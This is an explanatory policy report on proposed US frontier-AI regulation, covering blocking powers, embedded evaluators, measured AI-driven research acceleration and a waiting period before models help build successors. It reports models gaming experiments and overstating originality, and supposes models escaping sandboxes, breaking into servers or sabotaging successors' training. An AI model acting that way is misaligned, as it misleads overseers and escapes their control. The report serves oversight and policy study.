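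If a model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", the government could block its commercial release, its internal deployment or its training. Blocking release keeps the model from customers, but the company's researchers can still use it unless the government also blocks internal deployment. Blocking training prevents the company from finishing the model, so the agency would have to act on a forecast of its risk. The power to pull a model already in use would matter whenever testers missed something, and in June Amodei wanted an agency to have that power too, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

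Amodei's condition is that the government follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In American law, this usually means that an agency gives notice, sets out its evidence, hears the company's reply and issues a written decision that a court can review. Anthropic has reason to care about this, because an official with unchecked power to block models could use it against the company in a dispute. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* recounts that in February Anthropic was in a public fight with the Pentagon over the military's demand to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and that a defence official called Amodei a liar with a God complex.

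Anthropic had already set out the process in a confidential draft bill that it was showing to lawmakers. Politico obtained the draft in October, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarised it. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically examine each company and its frontier models. An evaluator who found a qualifying danger would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it to Commerce. The department would then have to present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other part of the government could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

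The danger would qualify only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. SB 53 uses the same two figures to define catastrophic risk. TechSpot mocked the cut-off, pointing out that a model expected to do $999 million of damage and kill 49 people would pass.

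The draft's figures describe the size of a possible harm but not its probability. This is a bigger problem than the cut-off being arbitrary, as any cut-off would be. A model that writes good code could conceivably contribute to a billion-dollar cyberattack, and a judge would need to know whether the chance was one in ten or one in a million.

Unlike the draft, the November principle extends the power to training and internal use. It also refers to an administrative process, in which an agency would normally decide first and a court would review the decision afterwards. Under the draft, the government must win in court before it can stop anything. This protects companies better against abuse, but it would work poorly in an emergency unless the model stays on hold until the judge rules.

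### The evaluators already working at Anthropic

The third principle would require every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, who would judge whether its safety practices and risk controls are adequate and verify that they work as the company describes. Both checks are necessary because a company can follow a policy that is inadequate or ignore one that is good.

Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily with three organisations. The first is METR, which has six staff there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The second is SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent engineered pandemics. The third is the consulting company Accenture,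 whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists its tasks as evaluating and red-teaming models (attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses), assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes all three as embedded with employee-like access. But in October, Anthropic used that phrase only for METR and said it was working with the other two "as evaluators". It was also in early talks with Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that access is not enough and that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

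METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but not all of its evidence. This is why Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, could stress that Anthropic has no veto, while EconoTimes stressed Anthropic's power to order redactions.

The first big test was METR's November 5 report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it. Readers can therefore see what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

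This is still an improvement on the usual terms, because METR can now at least say how much the withheld information mattered. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and then approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

**Financial independence.** Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR comes fairly close to meeting this standard. It is funded by donations and says it cannot accept any that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. AI companies do give it free access to their models, though, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

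Accenture is much further from the standard. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, although it said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government money would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, a combined average of at least $400 million a year. If they do, the evaluator with the closest commercial ties to Anthropic will have far more money behind it than METR has.

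When Anthropic announced the partnership in September, it acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A federal law would have to set those standards. Otherwise a company could satisfy the third principle by choosing a friendly evaluator and showing it very little.

The evaluators also create a security risk, because each one gives thieves another way to reach a company's secrets. In August METR disclosed that earlier in the year attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. It will be a more attractive target now that its staff can see nearly everything that Anthropic's risk team can.

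### One model under all three rules

Suppose an American company plans to begin training a frontier model in March. It first has to assess the model's risks. Because the model does not exist yet, the company has to extrapolate its abilities from those of earlier models. It can describe its own precautions much more exactly, including who will be able to copy the model and how staff would notice if a half-trained version started to cheat. The embedded evaluators read the assessment, question the people who wrote it and check that the monitoring is switched on. If the agency finds the risk unacceptable, it can stop the run at this stage.

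Training ends in June, and the company's engineers want the model to start writing code for them the same day. This use counts as internal deployment, so the company has to complete another assessment, this time of the trained model. The government's testers also have to examine the model at this stage, or the power to block internal deployment would be useless. Suppose they find that the model gives little help with biological weapons but can break into a well-defended network, and that it once left its sandbox during a test.

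The agency could forbid all internal use. A sensibly written law would also let it impose conditions, such as allowing 50 engineers to use the model under close monitoring. Anthropic has done something similar by choice, limiting the internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its controls, as Johnson reported. (Even if the agency approved ordinary internal use, Amodei's fourth principle would stop the company from using the model to improve later ones until a waiting period had passed.)

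In July one of the company's agents enters another firm's server without permission. The company must announce this, but it withholds the method of entry because criminals could copy it. It gives the full logs to the evaluators and the regulator, and the evaluators check the public account against the logs. Employee-like access helps most here, because an outsider could not tell whether the company had left out a second server.

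In September the company wants to sell the model. Some of its customers will be criminals, so the testers now try to get past the filters meant to stop dangerous requests. If they succeed, the agency blocks the release, and the company repairs the filters and tries again.

The outcome would be different under the October draft. The evaluators would report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would have to convince a judge that the model could do $1 billion of damage or cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The July break-in alone would not prove that. The government's lawyers would have to extrapolate from a small incident to a large one, much as Amodei did in September from the Hugging Face attack to a botnet that takes over the internet.

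### Judging risk in an immature science

At every stage described in this report, someone has to estimate how likely a model is to do serious harm. For biology and cybersecurity, testers can at least measure ability, for example by giving the model a network to attack and seeing whether it gets in. The risk of losing control of a model also depends on what it would do if it had the opportunity and no sign that anyone was checking.

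In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, says that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. She calls the science of this risk "nascent" and says even that is generous. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise for an evaluator to verify or disprove.

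If she is right, the third principle requires something that evaluators cannot yet fully do. They can confirm that a monitoring system is running and attack it to see what it misses. A METR employee spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic early in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. It is much harder to judge whether the monitoring is adequate, because that depends on what the model might try.

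METR and Anthropic have already disagreed over the same evidence. In February Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR's criticism of the argument does not imply that the risk was high.

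They differed again over Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold, a capability level chosen in advance to signal approaching danger. A regulator who relied on that threshold would have had to decide whether to believe Anthropic or METR.

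Better access might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence in its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. A judge would be hearing the evidence for the first time, unlike these specialists, who had seen the confidential material.

Cotra recommends that companies and evaluators publish far more of the evidence. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists outside the industry could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent. She admits that some redactions are unavoidable. Anthropic's stated reason for its November redactions is respectable, given that it wants the industry to slow down, but it is also convenient because the company has trade secrets. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. A government agency could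 tell if it read the unredacted version, which is a good argument for giving an agency the right to read it.

Lifland doubts that any procedure can eliminate contested judgements, given the state of the science. He still supports the blocking power, because he would rather have a government make these judgements badly than leave them to companies with a financial stake in the outcome.

A law could at least settle whether the developer must show that a model's risk is acceptable or the government must show that it isn't. An aircraft manufacturer must show that a new design meets the safety rules before it can get a certificate, and the regulator does not have to prove that the design is unsafe. Amodei compares AI models to aircraft, but his wording lets the government block a model *if* it presents an unacceptable risk, which seems to put the burden of proof on the government. The October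 draft explicitly puts it there. When the evidence is as ambiguous as METR found it, whoever has to prove the case will usually lose, so the choice of who bears the burden could matter more than the exact figures in the threshold.

### Bank supervisors and the power to punish

Amodei cites the banking industry as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Five days after the September essay, Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, attacked the comparison in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argued that bank supervisors are in banks only because the government requires them, and that their monitoring works because the government can impose "draconian fines". Anthropic had invited its evaluators, so it could presumably ask them to leave.

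In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) made the same complaint about METR in particular, arguing that it has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

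The comparison with banks looks weak. Examiners from the Federal Reserve and other agencies work inside the largest American banks all year. They are public employees with a legal right to see the bank's records. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives, and a senior examiner generally has to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. Neither METR nor its six staff at Anthropic had these powers in October. But METR can publish its findings, whereas bank examination reports are confidential.

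The November proposal answers much of Karpf's objection. The law would require companies to give evaluators access, so a company could not withdraw it after an embarrassing report. The evaluators would be backed by an agency able to stop a release or a training run, which could hurt a company that depends on selling its newest model more than a fine would. Amodei now says that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic's record supports him. Transformer reported in February that the company had rewritten its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe.

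An agency would hesitate to halt a company's main product because of a late incident report or a missing log file. For breaches that small, it needs fines large enough for the company to notice. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in its partnership with Accenture. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting AI companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. But such lawsuits usually come after somebody has been hurt, whereas bank examiners are supposed to act before that happens.

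Karpf also worried about how much evaluators would be paid. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that evaluators must either earn something similar, paid by people invested in Anthropic's success, or earn much less and eventually apply for a job there. He thought the result would look less like modern banking than like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

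A day later Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Accenture, which relies on Anthropic's software. That commercial relationship is a reason for concern, as it was when Arthur Andersen sold consulting services to Enron while auditing its accounts. Accenture was Andersen's sister firm until the two separated in 2000, but that is a coincidence and not evidence about the quality of Accenture's work. Karpf's description fits METR less well because METR's money comes from donors, although that doesn't stop its staff from moving to Anthropic later.

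After Enron, Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and required them to register with a new oversight board that can fine them. The October draft is similar in part, since evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and a lab could pay them only if this didn't affect their independence. To cover Accenture, an AI version of the consulting ban would have to apply to evaluators that are large customers of the labs as well as those that are suppliers.

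Karpf may also expect too much from punishment. The Federal Reserve had every power he mentions over Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The Fed's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough, even though they understood banking far better than anyone yet understands the risks of frontier AI.

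## AI that improves AI, and how far it has gone

Amodei's fourth principle, the speed limit, concerns using a frontier model to build the next one. He applies the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) to a range of such uses. At the low end, a model tunes the operations that run on AI chips so that training wastes less computing power, or filters its successor's training data. Full RSI is the high end, where people neither take part nor understand what the models do.

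Using a model to filter data can count as recursive self-improvement (RSI) even if progress never speeds up, so the claim that RSI has begun can be true without being alarming. The share of the work AI does and how much faster the work goes are separate measures, and neither shows whether people are still needed.

### How the loop works

After a company trains a model, its staff use it in their research to write code, run experiments and suggest changes to the training method. Some of these changes work, and researchers call them **compute multipliers** because they let a company get as much capability from one chip as it used to get from, say, one and a half. The company uses the improved method to train the next model, which is more capable and therefore a better research assistant, and the cycle repeats.

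Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. The cycle of AI improving AI therefore speeds up only if the help from AI grows faster than the difficulty.

Computing power limits the loop because researchers have to test their ideas, and coming up with ideas faster doesn't reduce the chip time each test needs. Some experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones, so they have to wait even when chips are free. Human judgement can be a bottleneck too. If people spend half of a project's time deciding what to try and interpreting the results, the project would go only twice as fast even if AI cut the other half to nothing.

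In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's research must be delivering improvements if AI has doubled the company's rate of progress. She treats capability as training compute times the compute multipliers, so their growth rates add. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, the multipliers must contribute three, so research has to deliver improvements three times as fast. Cotra estimates a speedup of about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and causes of the acceleration are uncertain.

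Research in turn needs both labour and chips for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

research output ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then allows for new ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at a factor of roughly ten, by which she means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. This is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

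Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But her result depends heavily on giving labour and chips equal weight. If labour had a weight of only one third, tripling output would take 27 times the labour.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The doubling Cotra starts from is METR's estimate. She did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

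METR's main published measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. METR compared the growth in Anthropic's scores since October 2025 with that from March 2024 to October 2025. News reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the earlier period as "a year ago".

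| Method | Rate of progress since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | Around 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 1.4 figure is the hardest to reconcile with METR's conclusion. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

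Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration because they saw only Anthropic's public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that those models alone could suggest ordinary growth with one jump, when the Mythos model arrived. That reading no longer fits the data once the unreleased models are included, and an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rises to about 1.9.

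METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Readers cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

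According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR disclosed a possible conflict of interest because one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, so METR reached no conclusion on that.

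The estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, and METR is uncertain how well it applies to messier work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So in October, AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's work a great deal while people still had to do or direct the most important parts.

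Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that document. Anthropic then said in the filing for its stock market listing that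 it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The plausible values run from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can really distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a rule that takes effect at exactly 2 leaves the company a lot of discretion.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own AI research and development in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). It said that AI was automating some components but that humans remained involved. The finding covers the whole process of building a model, so AI could greatly speed up some steps while slower ones limit the overall speed.

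In an interview published by the Financial Times on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He also credited it with the faster release schedule, which had produced four Gemini 4 models in quick succession. He did not claim that the process runs on its own, and he stressed that humans would keep oversight of it (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

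Both accounts can be true. AI could contribute a lot to each new model but only make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so that progress continues at its old pace. More frequent releases don't show that progress is faster, since a company can divide the same year's gains between two models or six. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. But Google DeepMind's October finding deserves more weight, at least for the period it covers, because it comes from a formal risk assessment, while Kavukcuoglu was describing his company's success to a newspaper just after it had launched new products.

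Anthropic may really have accelerated more than Google DeepMind. One finding also comes from an outside evaluator, METR, while the other is Google DeepMind's report on itself.

### Choosing experiments: the TasteVal study

METR and Google DeepMind looked at the progress of whole companies. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one skill behind that progress, which they call experimental research taste. It is the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. This skill could make limited computing power less of a constraint on progress, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs less chip time.

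Jaffe and Sherburn created eight tasks in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test plays the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result, so that programming skill doesn't distort the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts played the same role under the same limits, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the standard for judging the models.

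If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a given score and a model needs 10, the model's **compute multiplier** on this test is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and refused one of the eight tasks. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Across the leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

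The models' final scores, measured against the experts' scores, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Models are therefore getting much quicker at matching an expert's result, but the best result they can reach in 40 hours is improving at the same rate as before.

The tasks suited AI because each had a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of two Claude models roughly halved, though with so few tasks this could be chance. Models were also worse than experts at recognising when a gain was due to luck. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

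Jaffe and Sherburn also searched 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the published literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the result may not reflect a limit specific to AI. With forty hours on one chip, combining known methods skilfully may work better than inventing new ones.

### A test that required invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI task that did require something new. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to devise a training technique. It compared the results with SDPO, a technique in which an AI model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither Fable 5 nor Sol had seen.

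GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gains after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 made no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better, and Fable 5 wrote that it did so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups also exaggerated how original the methods were. A company that has to check everything its AI researchers report loses part of the time they save.

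GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did not fully solve the task, even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Owen and Bye concluded in October that AI was far from automating AI research, but they called recent progress exceptionally fast. Their early results involve only one invention, so SDPO's particular difficulty may explain part of the failure. The two models that had not seen the paper are also older than Opus 5.5.

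### Whether full RSI is near

The claim that full RSI is near depends on extrapolation. Suppose that progress which once took a year now takes six months, the next equal amount takes three months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. All of them together would fit into a single year. Research would reach some physical limit before the year ended, but AI might be far more capable than people by that point. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

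Mowshowitz likewise thinks a naive reading of METR's findings puts full RSI less than a year away. He quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

Jaffe and Sherburn similarly entered their three-month doubling time into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The probability that better research taste alone could sustain a runaway acceleration rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts, because the calculation assumes that taste improves as fast in a frontier company's research as in small tests on one chip.

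METR's study supports the premise of these extrapolations, that AI is already speeding up AI research at one leading company. It gives much less support to the idea that the speedup will compound, because METR estimated a single faster rate for the whole period since October 2025, which fits a steady new pace as well as a rising one. METR did not find a bottleneck, which is some evidence that progress could speed up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. On this evidence, full RSI by the end of 2027 is a serious possibility, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

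These studies also leave out half of Amodei's definition, because they measure speed, skill or human involvement but not whether people understand what the models are doing. People could lose that understanding before they stop being involved. If engineers kept approving changes they could no longer follow, their company could still truthfully report that humans were involved.

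## The proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days

Amodei proposes delaying recursive self-improvement (RSI) rather than banning it. After training a much more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to build better ones. Because RSI ranges from routine chores to models building their successors unaided, he wants "a principled way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes". He offers the waiting period as a promising idea in an early outline of a law, so the wording understandably has gaps, which Congress would have to fill.

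### The parts of the rule

Under the proposed rule, "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" must not help to "enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" until a waiting period ends. The period is "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency has discretion "to increase it substantially". The whole rule is one sentence, which Lifland and Häggström both quote.

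According to Parekh, the framework applies only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei does not say in that sentence whether a model must be more capable than the company's own earlier models or than every model anyone has built. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version suggests the second reading, since it applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities".

The choice matters most for a company in third place. Suppose it trains a model that is far better than its last one but only equals the leader's. The company has to wait if the law compares the model with the company's earlier ones, but if the comparison is with the frontier, it can start using the model at once and catch up while the leader waits. Companies don't know how capable their rivals' unreleased models are, so only an agency with access to all of them could apply the frontier test.

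The sentence also doesn't specify when the waiting period starts. Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of training, but training has no single obvious end. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Lawmakers would have to decide whether engineers may use checkpoints before the waiting period starts, and whether further training during the wait restarts it. If it does, the company would hesitate to fix a flaw it finds on day 50. Otherwise, the company could begin the wait with a rough version and keep improving it until day 90.

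As worded, the waiting period would forbid only using the model to improve later frontier models, not all internal deployment. The company could still sell the model during the wait, and its accountants could use it.

The agency could lengthen the wait, and Amodei gives no maximum in that sentence. A five-year wait would in effect ban new models from AI research. Congress would therefore have to decide what evidence justifies an extension and how long it can last.

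### Why a delay may be easier to define than a ban

A law that banned full RSI would have to specify how much human intervention and understanding is enough, and a company might comply by having an engineer approve every change without understanding any of them. A broader ban would also prohibit routine work that AI companies have done for years.

A waiting period replaces much of this with a date. It also makes mistakes less harmful, although this is an inference and Amodei does not argue it in the passage. If the rule catches harmless work, the company loses one model's help with it for two or three months and can use an older model in the meantime. Lawmakers can therefore define the forbidden use broadly without doing much harm.

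The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, adds that a delay has more effect when AI is improving faster. If models barely improve in three months, a company loses little by doing its research with a three-month-old model. But if their skill at choosing experiments doubles every three months, as Jaffe and Sherburn measured on small tasks, a 90-day wait means the company does its research with a model about half as efficient as its newest one. People who doubt that RSI will lead to runaway progress can accept such a rule because they expect it to slow research only a little.

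A company could also slow down by delaying the training of its next model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), which makes a proposal similar to Amodei's, rejects that option because researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay and could apply them all at once when it ended. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls this build-up a "software overhang" and notes that China could steal the unused methods. A wait before use causes less of this build-up because it slows the research itself.

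But once a model has waited, the rule would let it build its successor without any human involvement, so the wait alone does not separate ordinary use from full RSI. It only limits how often this can happen. If each generation has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can work on the next, there can be at most four to six generations a year, and fewer once training time is added. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), likewise quote Amodei as calling the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods in a nuclear reactor absorb neutrons and can hold the chain reaction at a steady rate. To forbid full RSI, the government would have to use its separate power to block a model's internal deployment.

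### What is supposed to happen during the wait

At a minimum, Amodei wants to prevent a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). The waiting period would be most useful for finding out whether the model can be trusted with that work. The AI Futures Project worries that a misaligned model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to serve the model's own aims. If testers discover such behaviour during the wait, the company can keep the model from working on its successor.

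A waiting period of 60 to 90 days is long by current standards. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most serious risks. METR received OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three weeks actively evaluating it. But annawang expects testing to need more time as models improve, because short tests are less likely to reveal problems that involve swarms of agents, long tasks or memory.

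The waiting-period sentence does not require any testing. Amodei's other principles do require risk assessments and testing, but a company could give its evaluators the model on day 55 of a 60-day wait and still be free to use it on day 61. Congress could prevent this by starting the waiting period when the evaluators receive the model.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the public to do some of the testing. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that no model may help build its successor until it has been available to the public for at least 90 days. AdamYedidia (2026) explains in *Dwarkesh on public model release* that the waiting period would then start at public release instead of at the end of training.

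Patel argues that if a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping somebody make a bioweapon, the company should not trust them to catch rogue agents poisoning the training data of the model's successor. He compares a company that keeps such a model for its own research to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. The argument is strong if the danger comes from the model's own aims, but weaker if it comes from the users. An obedient model that can design a pathogen is dangerous to sell because some customers want a pathogen, whereas the company's researchers presumably do not.

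Patel is also trying to stop companies from keeping their best models to themselves. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, calculates from METR's data that between late February and late September, Anthropic's internal models averaged about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the AECI, the company's capability index. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. Amodei's version allows but does not require a release during the wait, so a company could wait 90 days without releasing its model and then use it in secret.

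### Earlier proposals for deployment lags

Amodei's idea closely resembles what the AI Futures Project calls a **deployment lag**. In August the group suggested that companies should do AI research only with models that had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This was one of its four options for slowing the frontier, and the group said it had not examined it as deeply as some of the others.

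elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and a colleague, under their forum names), define the terms more closely. Under a lag of X months, a company may do AI research only with models that are X months old, or with newer ones no more capable than those. Under a *freeze*, the government picks a level of capability, and no model above it may do AI research at all. Either rule can cover internal use only, or public release as well. In these terms, Amodei proposes a short internal lag that an agency could stretch towards a freeze.

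The AI Futures Project's lag would be about three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's wait. A rule based only on a model's age also doesn't require anyone to judge which models are "significantly" more capable. But it would delay even a small, cheap new model that can do nothing earlier models couldn't, so the alternative based on capability is useful.

| Proposal | Models held back | Start of the clock | Length | Forbidden during the wait |
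|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | Not given in the rule | 60 to 90 days at first | Improving later frontier models |
| AI Futures Project | All models | End of training | Perhaps 9 months | Conducting or assisting AI research |
| annawang | Families with a model substantially more capable than the last one to finish its wait | Filing with an auditor | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing |
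| Patel | All models | Public release | At least 90 days | Building a successor |

annawang's version is the most precise about the clock. The developer sends an auditor a *hash* of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. The auditor can later use it to confirm that the model in use is the one that waited, without ever holding a copy. Developers could keep training a checkpoint during its wait, and in an emergency the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

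elifland and romeo consider lags about as good as compute caps, which limit the computing power a company spends on improving capabilities, or slightly worse. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag has more lasting benefits.

### Hard cases

Some everyday situations at an AI company show how much of the rule Congress would still have to write.

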